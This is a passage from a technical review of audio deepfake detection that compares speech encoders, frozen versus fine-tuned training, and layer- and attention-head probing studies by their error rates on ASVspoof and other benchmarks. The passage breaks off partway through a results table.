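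Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teffic-Audio*, reproduce the leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Their own system had the lowest pooled EER, at 1.45%, followed by commercial detectors from Modulate (1.59%), Resemble AI (2.10%) and Hiya (2.32%). Scores on the contest sets had fallen well below those of the contests themselves:

| Test set | Organisers' baselines | Best result at the time | Lowest on the leaderboard, July 2026 |
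|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 8.09% and 9.57% | 0.22% (contest winner) | 0.04% |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA | 9.26% (the best of four) | 0.82% (fine-tuned XLS-R, 2022) | 0.08% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 29.12% and 36.04% | 2.59% (open winner, 2024) | 0.38% |

The 2019 and 2021 sets no longer separate the best systems, and a near-perfect score on them doesn't carry over to ASVspoof 5, where the detector with the lowest EERs on both older sets had an EER of 12.9%. Scores in the ASVspoof 5 column may not be comparable with each other. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's report, lists leaderboard scores of 0.38% to 0.79% for four commercial detectors in November 2026, but warns that the leaderboard does not document which part of the evaluation data it uses.

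Waveform classifiers are near the bottom of the leaderboard. In Dowerah and colleagues' original results, AASIST had a pooled EER of 33.2% and RawNet2 35.7%, while the best open-source system built on XLS-R had 15.7%. All three were trained only on ASVspoof 2019. But systems with an encoder did not always do better. Three that paired one with ECAPA, a classifier from speaker recognition, had EERs of 28.8% with wav2vec 2.0, 33.5% with WavLM and 43.0% with HuBERT. The WavLM and HuBERT systems were worse than AASIST, which has less than a hundredth of their parameters.

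Training data and augmentation can matter as much as the choice of model. Lin and colleagues trained one fixed architecture on a mixture of public fake-speech collections and got a pooled EER of 7.16%. Sampling every generator equally often lowered it to 6.46%, and adding more real speech lowered it to 5.44%. Varied augmentation, including room echo, background noise, nine kinds of compression and lost data packets, then lowered it to 1.45%. The encoder was the same throughout, but someone who saw only the first and last scores might credit the improvement to a better one.

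Leaderboard figures for old systems can also change. RawNet2's EER on ASVspoof 2019 is 4.59% in Dowerah and colleagues' paper but 33.04% in the July 2026 snapshot. The original paper reported 4.66%, so the 33.04% figure probably comes from a fault or a change in how the model was run. Most of the top entries are proprietary, so outsiders know little about their training data.

### Several models with one training recipe

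Lin and colleagues also trained different models with the same data, sampling and augmentation. This is the closest available comparison between a waveform classifier and encoders under modern conditions. Their training collection has about seven million recordings, compared with 25,380 in ASVspoof 2019 LA. They fine-tuned the encoders, including w2v-BERT 2.0, which their leading system uses.

| Model | Parameters | Pooled EER, 14 test sets | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
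|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.3 million | 15.7% | 15.9% | 2.2% |
| WavLM Base | 118 million | 9.4% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| XLS-R, smaller version | 340 million | 6.1% | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| XLS-R, larger version | 963 million | 4.4% | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| WavLM Large | 315 million | 4.3% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 | 590 million | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Every encoder had a clearly lower pooled EER than AASIST. But better data helped about as much. The recipe cut AASIST's pooled EER from 32.8% on the leaderboard to 15.7%, slightly better than the best XLS-R system trained only on ASVspoof 2019 (16.1% in the same snapshot). On In-the-Wild, AASIST almost matched the smaller XLS-R and beat WavLM Base.

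Pretraining cannot be credited with the whole remaining gap, because the encoders are also hundreds of times larger than AASIST, and Lin and colleagues did not train a network of the same size from random weights. They also developed the recipe on w2v-BERT, and it may not suit a small network. AASIST's EER on ASVspoof 2019, for example, was 16.2% with this recipe and 0.8% with the original one. The training collection also includes the official training parts of some test sets, although the generators in the test parts often differ.

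Size does not explain the differences among the encoders. The larger XLS-R has more parameters than w2v-BERT 2.0 but three times its pooled EER. A 106-million-parameter version of w2v-BERT, cut down to its first four layers, reached an EER of 3.3%, lower than either XLS-R model. The encoder's pretraining therefore seems to matter even after extensive fine-tuning.

Some researchers further train pretrained encoders on large collections of real and fake speech before fitting them to a particular benchmark. Ge and colleagues did this in 2025 with the AntiDeepfake models, which Lin and colleagues cite on the importance of large datasets for adapting pretrained encoders. The method has reached the commercial literature, where *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) cites a two-billion-parameter version of XLS-R. Because such a model has had further training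 on real and fake speech, its success, like that of any fine-tuned encoder, would be weak evidence about encoders trained only for other purposes.

### Twenty frozen encoders

For their benchmark, Spoof-SUPERB, Ali and colleagues tested twenty encoders without retraining them. They gave each frozen encoder the same small classifier, which uses a learned mixture of all the encoder's layers. They trained the classifiers on ASVspoof 2019 LA and tested them on eight test sets, one of which consists of ASVspoof 2019 recordings with added babble noise and very long reverberation.

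| Input to the classifier | Mean EER, eight test sets | ASVspoof 2019 LA | The same material with noise and reverberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 17.4% | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| UniSpeech-SAT | 19.5% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| WavLM Large | 20.6% | 2.3% | 12.1% |
| HuBERT Large | 22.7% | 2.8% | 13.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 28.6% | 7.7% | 30.4% |
| TERA | 36.2% | 9.1% | 57.6% |
| Mockingjay, 960-hour version | 39.2% | 13.8% | 59.3% |
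| Filter-bank energies, no encoder | 46.5% | 42.8% | 47.7% |

In the last row, which serves as a control, the classifier used only the energy in each frequency band and did little better than chance, even on data like its training set. With XLS-R's representations, it was wrong about 2% of the time. The encoder had made evidence accessible that the classifier could not extract on its own, which the theory of usable information allows for.

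XLS-R and wav2vec 2.0 Large make a fairly clean comparison because they have the same type and number of layers and the same pretraining task. XLS-R was trained on more than 400,000 hours of speech in many languages and wav2vec 2.0 Large on 60,000 hours, and XLS-R's mean EER was 11 points lower. This comparison can't separate the effect of more hours from that of more languages. The smaller wav2vec 2.0 Base had a mean EER of 28.4% and did as well as the Large version, so size alone did not help in this family.

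Ali and colleagues conclude that encoders trained to tell correct targets from wrong ones transfer better than those trained to reconstruct sound, such as TERA and Mockingjay. That comparison is confounded because most of the reconstruction models are older and smaller. Among models of about 90 million parameters pretrained on the same 960 hours of speech, Mockingjay had a mean EER of 39.2%, against 28.4% for wav2vec 2.0 Base and 25.9% for HuBERT Base. The pretraining task therefore probably matters, though the models also differ in their input.

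Noise and reverberation hurt every encoder's accuracy. XLS-R's error rate rose almost fivefold, and TERA and Mockingjay did worse than chance. Compression did much less harm. Across the eleven codec conditions of ASVspoof 5, XLS-R's average EER was 13.5%, close to its 14.4% on the full set. Dowerah and colleagues also found that an XLS-R detector's EER on a set of vocoded speech rose from 2.0% to 9.1% with background noise and to 21.4% with reverberation. They didn't run the same test on a waveform classifier, so their results don't show which kind of detector is affected more.

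Spoof-SUPERB has no waveform classifier either, but Dowerah and colleagues' results include AASIST and the fine-tuned XLS-R system from 2022. Both were trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA, as were Ali and colleagues' classifiers.

| Test set | AASIST on the waveform | Frozen XLS-R, small classifier | Fine-tuned XLS-R with AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 0.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA | 11.5% | 14.1% | 0.8% |
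| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 21.1% | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 35.5% | 14.4% | 16.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 43.0% | 20.1% | 11.2% |

The waveform classifier did slightly better than the frozen encoder on the two test sets whose speech comes from the same studio corpus as the training data. On the three sets with other speech, its error rate was more than twice the encoder's. We would expect this pattern if the encoder mainly helps detection transfer to speech from other sources. However, the figures come from different laboratories, and Ali and colleagues ran each model only once.

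Freezing the encoder works better on some test sets, and fine-tuning works better on others. The fine-tuned system was trained with augmentation designed for phone lines, which helps explain its 0.8% error rate on 2021 LA. When Tak and colleagues used augmentation suited to compression, the same design averaged 3.7% on the DF set, slightly better than the frozen encoder. On ASVspoof 5, the two laboratories may not have used exactly the same recordings.

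### Frozen against fine-tuned encoders

*Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection* (Hurt, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2026) runs frozen and fine-tuned encoders through the same pipeline. The two frozen encoders are XEUS and XLSR-53. XEUS has 577 million parameters and was trained on over a million hours of speech in 4,057 languages, partly to undo the effects of reverberation. XLSR-53, a forerunner of XLS-R, has 315 million parameters and covers 53 languages.

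Hurt and colleagues first combined each encoder's vectors with hand-designed spectral features. They then classified the result with either AASIST or MHFA, a pooling method whose eight attention heads weigh moments of the recording differently. They trained only these added parts, which have 330,000 to 390,000 parameters. For comparison, they also fine-tuned all of XLSR-53 with an AASIST classifier, about 316 million parameters. Every system was trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA without augmentation, and each run was repeated with three random seeds. The table gives the mean EER in percent and the standard deviation across seeds, both rounded to one decimal place.

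| System | 2019 LA | 2021 LA | 2021 DF | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned XLSR-53, AASIST | 2.5 ± 1.7 | 11.8 ± 0.9 | 6.3 ± 3.6 | 24.4 ± 6.4 | 27.8 ± 2.2 |
| Frozen XLSR-53, AASIST | 15.1 ± 4.7 | 26.1 ± 0.7 | 29.0 ± 3.0 | 39.1 ± 3.7 | 39.5 ± 4.1 |
| Frozen XLSR-53, MHFA | 21.8 ± 16.7 | 35.1 ± 8.3 | 35.0 ± 4.6 | 40.5 ± 7.8 | 39.6 ± 8.0 |
| Frozen XEUS, AASIST | 2.2 ± 0.4 | 14.6 ± 2.4 | 9.2 ± 2.6 | 36.1 ± 2.0 | 23.0 ± 5.2 |
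| Frozen XEUS, MHFA | 2.1 ± 0.2 | 10.9 ± 1.3 | 8.0 ± 0.6 | 34.0 ± 3.0 | 16.7 ± 0.8 |
| Frozen WavLM Large, MHFA | 4.5 ± 0.5 | 22.4 ± 3.7 | 9.7 ± 0.8 | 31.8 ± 1.0 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

In the main comparison, frozen XEUS with MHFA did much better than fine-tuned XLSR-53 on ASVspoof 5 (16.67% against 27.81%) and much worse on In-the-Wild (34.04% against 24.37%). The two were close on 2021 LA and DF. Hurt and colleagues report a small but statistically clear advantage for XEUS on 2021 LA and for XLSR-53 on DF. Their test resamples the recordings, though, and in both cases the gap between the means is smaller than the variation between seeds, so another three runs might reverse either result.

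These two systems use different encoders and different classifiers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of freezing. With XLSR-53 and AASIST held constant, fine-tuning gave a lower mean EER than freezing on all five test sets. On ASVspoof 5, freezing XLSR-53 raised the EER from 27.81% to 39.51%. Replacing it with frozen XEUS then lowered the EER to 22.97%, and replacing AASIST with MHFA lowered it further to 16.67%. On In-the-Wild, freezing raised the EER by nearly 15 points, and the two replacements lowered it by only 5.

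Hurt and colleagues did not fine-tune XEUS, so they did not directly test whether it works better frozen. Their results for WavLM Large, which is about the size of XLSR-53, give some indirect evidence. With both encoders frozen, WavLM Large did much better than XLSR-53 on most of the five sets, but its mean EER was higher than that of fine-tuned XLSR-53 on all five.

XEUS's advantage over XLSR-53 is better supported. Hurt and colleagues repeated the comparison using only each encoder's final layer, then using the average of its last four layers. XEUS had the lower EER in all ten pairings of method and test set. It may have processed some of the real test speech during pretraining, because its pretraining data includes the studio corpus used for ASVspoof 2019 and the audiobook corpus used for ASVspoof 5. But XLSR-53 was also pretrained on the audiobook corpus, and its EER on ASVspoof 5 was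 still 23 points higher. Prior exposure therefore can't fully explain XEUS's advantage, but these data don't show how much it contributed.

The frozen XLSR-53 figures may overstate how much freezing the encoder hurts detection. Hurt and colleagues used the last four layers of XLSR-53, although earlier research that they cite found the most useful evidence in the lower and middle layers. Fine-tuning can bring that evidence into the last layers, but freezing prevents this. Ali and colleagues' classifiers could draw on every layer, and they reached 14.4% on ASVspoof 5 with XLS-R, a closely related encoder. The fine-tuned system may also have been at a disadvantage, because the paper doesn't make clear whether it received the spectral features that the frozen systems had.

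Results also varied widely between training runs. Three runs of frozen XLSR-53 with MHFA, identical except for the seed, had EERs of 10.40%, 14.03% and 40.95% on ASVspoof 2019. The fine-tuned system's EER on In-the-Wild ranged from 18.93% to 31.37%, and its development error did not predict such differences. In one run, development EER stayed at 0.12% from the tenth epoch to the fifteenth (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while the error on other test sets changed. A paper that reports one run on data this narrow could by chance reach the opposite conclusion about freezing. Frozen XEUS varied less than the fine-tuned system on three of the four out-of-domain sets, which helps anyone who can train a detector only once.

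Broader training data can make a frozen encoder competitive with the commercial systems, at least on some test sets. In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) froze the encoder of a small version of Whisper and trained its decoder to output the word "Genuine" or "Spoofing". A module between the two compresses the representations by an amount that depends on the recording. The system averaged 1.51% EER on ADD 2022 (a Chinese benchmark), FakeOrReal and In-the-Wild, which they report is 60.7% lower than the error rate of Resemble AI's three-billion-parameter detector. Its EER was 3.91% to 5.65% on five languages absent from its training data. However, the trained decoder is a large pretrained network, so a small probe on the same encoder might do much worse.

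## Probing experiments on layers, attention heads and neurons

The accuracy of a detector with a frozen encoder depends on which encoder layers its classifier uses. In probing experiments, researchers train small classifiers on separate parts of a frozen model and compare their error rates. The results can show which parts contain evidence of synthesis and sometimes suggest what that evidence is. They also help in interpreting benchmarks, because a poor choice of layers can make an encoder seem much worse than it is.

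### DeepSonar and neuron activations

In *DeepSonar*, Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) were probably the first to detect synthetic speech from the neurons of another model. They ran each recording through a speaker-recognition network, which tells people apart by their voices, and passed its neuron activations (the number each neuron outputs for a given input) to a small classifier. They conjectured that the activations would give the classifier a cleaner signal than the sound would.

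A recording produces far more activations than a small classifier can use, so DeepSonar condenses them with one of two measures. The "average count neuron" measure, or ACN, counts the active neurons in each layer. A neuron is active if its output exceeds a threshold $\delta_l$, which is the average output of all neurons in layer $l$ over all training recordings:

$$\text{ACN}(l,i) = \left|\{x \in l : \varphi(x,i) > \delta_l\}\right|,$$

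where $\varphi(x,i)$ is the output of neuron $x$ on recording $i$. This gives one number per layer. The "top-k activated neurons" measure, or TKAN, keeps the $k$ largest outputs in each layer, with $k = 5$. It records the values but not which neurons produced them.

The reported accuracy of 98.1% is an average over both measures and three datasets. With TKAN, accuracy was at least 99.98% on every dataset. With ACN, it was above 99.7% on two datasets but only 89.3% on the largest, which contained speech from commercial text-to-speech products.

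These figures are weak evidence of how well DeepSonar would detect current fakes. The generators date from roughly 2016 to 2019, and one dataset used a conversion tool that was the baseline in a 2018 contest. Wang and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Two of the datasets had a single source of fakes, so the classifier was trained and tested on fakes from the same system. In the Chinese dataset, the real speech came from an existing corpus and the fakes were ancient poetry read by Baidu's synthesiser, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the source of a recording. DeepSonar easily beat an older method based on spectral correlations, which averaged 66.4%, but Wang and colleagues did not compare it with a neural network trained on the waveform.

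### Probing an encoder layer by layer

Later researchers replaced the speaker-recognition network with encoders such as XLS-R and WavLM. A typical layer-probing experiment has four steps:

1. Run labelled real and fake recordings through the frozen encoder and save the vectors from every layer.
2. Pool each layer's vectors over time, for example by averaging them, to get one vector per recording.
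3. Train a separate classifier on each layer's pooled vectors.
4. Compute each classifier's EER on test recordings and compare the layers.

The encoder, the recordings and the type of classifier stay the same, so a lower EER means this type of classifier can use the evidence in that layer more easily.

Serrano, Duroselle and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion*, applied this procedure to six encoders. They trained without augmentation on ASVspoof 5, whose training set has eight attacks made with only four text-to-speech systems. For every encoder, the error rate was high in the early layers, fell sharply in the intermediate ones and rose again towards the output. They also trained MHFA, an attention-based classifier that learns how to combine all the layers.

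| Encoder | Best single layer | Mean EER, best layer | Mean EER, all layers | In-the-Wild, best layer | In-the-Wild, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 6 of 24 | 10.6% | 9.4% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| WavLM Large | 8 of 24 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| MMS | 9 of 48 | 12.3% | 13.8% | 17.0% | 18.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 8 of 12 | 20.7% | 18.2% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| WavLM Base | 4 of 12 | 22.0% | 15.2% | 17.8% | 16.7% |
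| BEATs | 6 of 12 | 24.1% | 25.4% | 42.0% | 40.2% |

The means cover four test sets: In-the-Wild, ASVspoof 5, a selection from MLAAD in seven non-English languages, and a set of fakes designed to imitate disinformation. The single layer had the lower mean for three encoders, and the mixture did for the other three. The single-layer figures, which Serrano and colleagues describe as those of an "oracle", are optimistic because they picked the best layers by hand after comparing test results.

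The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice between one layer and all of them, and the ranking of encoders changed with the test set. BEATs, an encoder for general audio rather than speech, had the lowest single-layer EER on the MLAAD selection (4.1%) but the highest on In-the-Wild (42.0%).

El Kheir, Samih and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Layer-wise Analysis of SSL Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, used a different measure of importance. (SSL stands for self-supervised learning, which is pretraining without human labels.) Instead of one classifier per layer, they trained a single classifier on a weighted sum of all layers,

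$$h = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l h_l,$$

where the weights $w_l$ add up to one and training adjusts them along with the classifier. The largest weights fell on the lower layers, mostly layers 1 to 6 in 12-layer encoders and layers 1 to 12 in 24-layer ones. For recordings in which only part of the speech was fake, the weights shifted to higher layers.

A layer's weight is an imperfect measure of its importance, because layers whose vectors contain larger numbers can contribute a lot with a small weight, and because the weights reflect what helps on the training data. El Kheir and colleagues therefore also removed the upper layers and trained new classifiers on the remaining ones. The smaller encoders averaged 20.98% EER with six layers and 21.74% with all twelve. The larger ones averaged 17.78% with twelve layers and 17.97% with all twenty-four.

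Two Chinese test sets dominate these averages, with error rates of 45% to 74% regardless of the number of layers. The upper layers helped on some other sets. With the simpler of two classifiers, the larger wav2vec 2.0 encoder's EER on ASVspoof 2021 LA fell from 5.96% with twelve layers to 4.63% with twenty-four. The experiment supports using half an encoder to save computing time, but the upper layers may contain evidence that duplicates what the lower ones provide.

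### Late layers and voice quality in WavLM

Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection*, found the best evidence of spoofing in a layer much closer to the output. They used a frozen WavLM Base and the ASVspoof 5 data. For each of the twelve transformer layers and their input, they computed the mean and standard deviation over time of each of 768 values, and trained a linear classifier on these 1,536 numbers. The EER generally fell with depth. Layer 11 had the lowest EER, at 3.33% on the development recordings and 6.07% on the evaluation recordings. Layer 12 had an evaluation EER of 7.3%.

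They then tested all 8,191 combinations of the thirteen sets of vectors. A linear classifier using layers 7, 9, 10, 11 and 12 had an evaluation EER of 6.1%, compared with 8.08% for one using all thirteen sets. The classifier with every layer could give zero weight to the unhelpful ones, so its higher error must come from training. With 19,968 inputs, it has more ways to fit chance patterns in the training data.

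The five-layer result has two weaknesses. It is no better than layer 11 alone. Mallat and colleagues also report choosing combinations by development error, but a different set, layers 6, 9, 10, 11 and 12, had a slightly lower development error (2.02% against 2.06%) and an evaluation EER of 7.25%.

The best layer also depended on the generator. One attack in the development set uses unit selection, which joins short pieces of recorded human speech. Its EER fell from as much as 80% in the early layers to about 5% in the late ones. But three text-to-speech systems in the evaluation set had EERs above 30% in the late layers and lower ones in the middle. For seven attacks with adversarial filters, the EER stayed above 20% at every layer.

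These figures are hard to reconcile with an overall EER of 6.07%. If an attack's own EER is above 20%, a threshold that flags only 6% of real recordings must miss more than 20% of that attack's fakes. Since the overall EER means that only about 6% of all fakes are missed at that threshold, the ten difficult attacks could make up at most about 30% of the fakes, although they are ten of the sixteen attacks in the evaluation set.

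To find out what the layers encode, Mallat and colleagues measured how closely each one tracks 17 acoustic properties. They used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the combination of a layer's values that correlates best with a given property. Most properties peaked in the middle of the encoder. The spectral centroid, a measure of how bright a voice sounds, reached 0.96 at layer 7. Three measures of voice quality instead rose with depth:

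| Property | Meaning | Input to the transformer layers | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jitter | Small irregularities in the length of successive vocal-fold cycles | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Shimmer | Small irregularities in their loudness | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | Energy in the regular part of the voice compared with noise | 0.55 | 0.94 |

Vocoders often distort these properties, so Mallat and colleagues suggest that the late layers detect fakes well because they encode voice quality. In a two-dimensional map of layer 11, the attacks formed a continuous arc with real speech at one end. The researchers interpret this arc as a scale of vocal naturalness.

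The explanation is plausible but unproven. The correlation with voice quality was highest at layer 12, but detection was worse there than at layer 11. The analysis also mixed real and fake recordings. If fakes have unusual jitter, any layer that separates them from real speech will correlate with jitter, even if the classifier relies on another cue. Measuring the correlations in real speech alone would help rule this out. A stronger test would remove jitter information from the vectors and measure detection again.

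### Why the studies name different layers

Differences between encoders explain only part of the disagreement, because four studies tested the 12-layer version of WavLM and favoured different layers. The fourth, *A Head-Level Investigative Study of Self-Supervised Backbones for Synthetic Speech Detection* (Mallat, Panariello and colleagues, 2026), compared layers before examining individual attention heads.

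| Study | Pooling over time | How the study ranked layers | Favoured layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Kheir and colleagues | Learned weighting of moments, or AASIST | Learned weights across several kinds of fake audio | 1–6 |
| Serrano and colleagues | Mean | EER on several unfamiliar test sets, judged by hand | 4 |
| Mallat and colleagues, attention heads | Mean | EER on a sample of ASVspoof 5 development recordings | 7 |
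| Mallat and colleagues, layers | Mean and standard deviation | EER on ASVspoof 5 development recordings | 11 |

The two studies by Mallat and colleagues are the most closely comparable. Both trained linear classifiers on the ASVspoof 5 training recordings and ranked layers on the dataset's development attacks. The main difference is that one added the standard deviation, which measures how much each value varies during a recording. Some of the evidence in the late layers may lie in this variation, which a plain average discards. However, the attention-head study also cropped every recording to four seconds and used a smaller sample, so pooling may not account for the whole shift from layer 7 to layer 11.

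The best layer depends on the test set because generators leave different traces. A layer that performs well on ASVspoof 5 may do badly on recordings from the internet, and Serrano and colleagues chose layer 4 as a compromise between several collections. The best layer probably also depends on the classifier, because classifiers can rely on different cues. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) compared three classifiers that all used WavLM's representations. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of the paper, AASIST relied mainly on the parts of a recording without speech, a second classifier on particular speech sounds, and a third on the overall spectrum and the boundaries between words.

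Which layer works best therefore depends on the whole experimental setup. But the studies agree that the final layer is usually a poor choice, which matters because some detectors use it by default.

### Selecting layers for unfamiliar recordings

Beheshti and colleagues used layer probing to design a detector. For each XLS-R layer, they computed the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of every value over time. They then trained a classifier of 200 decision trees on ASVspoof 2019 LA and scored each layer by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real recordings accepted and the share of fakes caught. Layers 19, 6, 17 and 7 had the highest average scores over six test sets, from 76.4% to 79.0%.

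They used decision trees because logistic regression, a linear method, had near-chance accuracy on unfamiliar data. This seems to conflict with Serrano and colleagues' result of 5.6% EER on In-the-Wild, since their classifier for XLS-R layer 6 only averages vectors and applies linear steps. However, the two studies used different training data and different measures. If all the scores shift on a new collection, a linear probe can have near-chance accuracy at its fixed threshold and still have a low EER.

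For the final detector, Beheshti and colleagues kept XLS-R frozen and trained a neural classifier on the four selected layers. They compared it with published results from three other systems trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA:

| Design | Trained parameters | ASVspoof 2019 LA | ASVspoof 2021 DF | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen XLS-R, four selected layers | 1.34 million | 3.22% | 3.23% | 4.94% |
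| Frozen XLS-R, a separate classifier for every layer | 25 small classifiers | 5.27% | not reported | 6.90% |
| Encoder with small trained add-on matrices | 3.59 million | 0.54% | 3.99% | 6.81% |
| Fully fine-tuned XLS-R, all layers | 318 million | 0.10% | 1.53% | 4.78% |

On In-the-Wild, the frozen system almost matched the fully fine-tuned one. The gap of 0.16 percentage points is half the standard deviation across the frozen system's training runs (0.32 points). The fine-tuned system did clearly better on the other two sets, and its designers did not report results on ASVspoof 5, where the frozen system had an EER of 11.03%. The table therefore supports freezing as a way to reduce training compute, but it doesn't show that freezing is more robust than fine-tuning.

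The improvement over the frozen system with all layers, from 6.90% to 4.94%, may come only partly from layer selection. That system added the scores of 25 separate classifiers, while Beheshti and colleagues combined the layers inside one classifier. They did not train their own classifier on all layers, which would have separated the two effects.

Their comparisons within one design are more informative. A detector using only layers 6 and 19 had an average EER of 4.53% over five cross-domain test sets, about the same as with the four selected layers (4.59% in the same training run). With layer 19 alone, the average was 6.94%. Seven other combinations from the same parts of the encoder averaged between 4.69% and 5.15%, differences similar in size to the variation between runs. But layers 1, 2, 23 and 24 together averaged 25.28%. Beheshti and colleagues conclude that useful layers cluster in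 zones, and that a detector needs layers from the right zones more than it needs any particular layer.

Layers 1, 2, 23 and 24 were a bad choice, but in-domain error barely showed it, with an EER of only 0.39% on the ASVspoof 2019 development set. Selecting layers by that figure alone could produce a detector that fails on other recordings.

### Frozen XLSR-53 and its last layers

The zones differ between encoders, even when they have the same number of layers. This may explain part of the poor result for frozen XLSR-53 in Hurt and colleagues' comparison. Beheshti and colleagues repeated their procedure on three encoders with 24 layers each:

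| Encoder | Selected layers | Mean EER, selected layers | Mean EER, mostly final layers | Mean EER, layers 1, 2, 23 and 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 6, 7, 17, 19 | 4.6% | 8.7% | 25.3% |
| WavLM Large | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 7.1% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| XLSR-53 | 14, 17, 20, 21 | 8.9% | 19.4% | 31.8% |

Hurt and colleagues took their features from XLSR-53's last four layers, 21 to 24, of which only layer 21 is among those selected here. The closest set to theirs that Beheshti and colleagues tested, layers 3, 22, 23 and 24, had more than twice the mean error of the selected layers. A better choice of layers might therefore have roughly halved the error of frozen XLSR-53. The general advice to use lower and middle layers would have been wrong for this encoder, because its most useful layers came later.

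Layer choice is probably only part of the explanation. With an AASIST classifier, Hurt and colleagues' frozen XLSR-53 had an EER of 39.1% on In-the-Wild, about twice the 19.4% average for mostly final layers, although that average includes other test sets. Beheshti and colleagues trimmed silence and added echo and noise during training, while Hurt and colleagues used no augmentation. XLSR-53 is also a weaker encoder than XLS-R. Even with selected layers, its EER on In-the-Wild was 13.0%, compared with 4.6% for XLS-R.

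That 13.0% is still well below the 24.4% that Hurt and colleagues reported for a fully fine-tuned XLSR-53, also trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA. The two laboratories' training methods differ too much to conclude that freezing is better, but the large advantage Hurt and colleagues found for fine-tuning XLSR-53 may depend on their choice of layers and training method.

### The objection that the test sets chose the layers

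Beheshti and colleagues ranked layers by their scores on the same test sets they later used to evaluate the detector. The selected layers may partly suit those recordings, so the final error rates could be too optimistic. Researchers usually avoid this problem by choosing the layers on one group of datasets and reporting results on another.

They reply that the layer probes and the final classifier share no parameters, and that the ranking changes little when they leave out one dataset at a time. Layers 6 and 19 stayed in the top four in all six trials, and layer 17 did in four. Layer 7 did in only two, and layer 11 usually replaced it. They add that substituting layer 11 raises the average error by only 0.10 percentage points, but in their results table layer 11 replaces layer 17, not layer 7.

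This reply answers most of the objection. The ranking is stable and swaps within a zone have little effect, so the bias is probably small compared with the difference between good and bad zones. However, they did not choose layers with one dataset left out, retrain the detector with those layers, and test it on that dataset. The 0.16-point difference from the fine-tuned system on In-the-Wild is small enough that a slight bias could matter.

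They also cite an EER of 0.86% on the ASVspoof 5 development set, which they did not use to select layers. This set is only partly independent, because they did use the evaluation set from the same collection to select layers. They say the two sets share the same attacks, but Mallat and colleagues list attacks A09 to A16 in the development set and A17 to A32 in the evaluation set.

The method also requires varied labelled data, which limits its use in practice. A bank choosing layers this way would need real and fake recordings from several sources outside its main training set.

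### Removing individual attention heads

WavLM Base has twelve attention heads in each layer. For every moment in a recording, each head uses its own weights to mix information from all moments, and an output matrix $W_O$ combines the heads' results. Mallat and colleagues removed one head at a time from the best layer of WavLM Base (layer 7) and of wav2vec 2.0 Base (layer 5).

To remove head $h$, they set its 64 columns in the output matrix to zero:

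$$W_O[:,\, 64h : 64(h+1)] \leftarrow 0.$$

The trained probe and the rest of the encoder stayed the same. If the EER rose, the head had been helping detection, and if it fell, the head had been interfering. This is stronger evidence than decoding information from a head, because it measures how the detector performs without the head's contribution.

In WavLM, removing any one of three heads raised the EER by 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points, while removing most of the others had little effect. Mallat and colleagues then ranked the heads and removed the lowest-ranked ones together. Removing three from WavLM lowered the EER from 5.66% to 4.92%, a relative reduction of 13%, and removing four from wav2vec 2.0 lowered it from 6.85% to 5.31%, a relative reduction of 22%. The largest improvements were on the attacks that the full layer detected worst.

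They ranked the heads on one sample of development recordings and measured the gains on another. But both samples contained the same eight attacks, so they selected the heads using labelled examples of every generator in the test. On the evaluation attacks, they report only the effect of removing single heads. Removing a helpful head raised the error more on these attacks than on the development ones (by up to 2.6 points in WavLM), and removing any one of the interfering heads in wav2vec 2.0 lowered it by 2 to 3 points. The roles of the heads therefore seem to carry over to newer attacks, but the overall reductions of 13% and 22% were measured only on development recordings.

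The information an attention head encoded did not reliably indicate its role in detection. A classifier using the output of any single head in WavLM's layer 7 could identify, with 76% to 82% accuracy, which of eight attacks had produced a fake (chance was 12.5%). But the best single head had an EER of 11.3% for separating real from fake speech, twice that of the full layer. Some heads helped detect certain attacks but made others harder to detect.

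### Detecting fakes from attention patterns

The same study also tested whether the attention weights could reveal a fake without the representations. Let $a_{ij}$ be the weight that a head gives to moment $j$ when it processes moment $i$. The entropy of the head's attention at moment $i$ is

$$H_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\log_2 \frac{1}{a_{ij}},$$

and Mallat and colleagues averaged it over all the moments in a recording.

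Entropy rises as a head spreads its attention over more moments. A four-second clip has 199 moments, so the maximum entropy is $\log_2 199$, or about 7.6 bits.

Fake speech produced slightly more concentrated attention than real speech. The difference was at most 0.15 bits in WavLM and 0.20 bits in wav2vec 2.0, but it was statistically significant in at least 130 of the 144 heads in each encoder. It was largest in the layer where the ordinary probe worked best. Mallat and colleagues suggest that synthesis errors are confined to a few moments and that the heads concentrate on those moments.

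They trained a logistic regression on the 144 entropy values for each recording:

| Input to the classifier | WavLM Base | wav2vec 2.0 Base |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged representation from the best layer | 5.4% | 6.4% |
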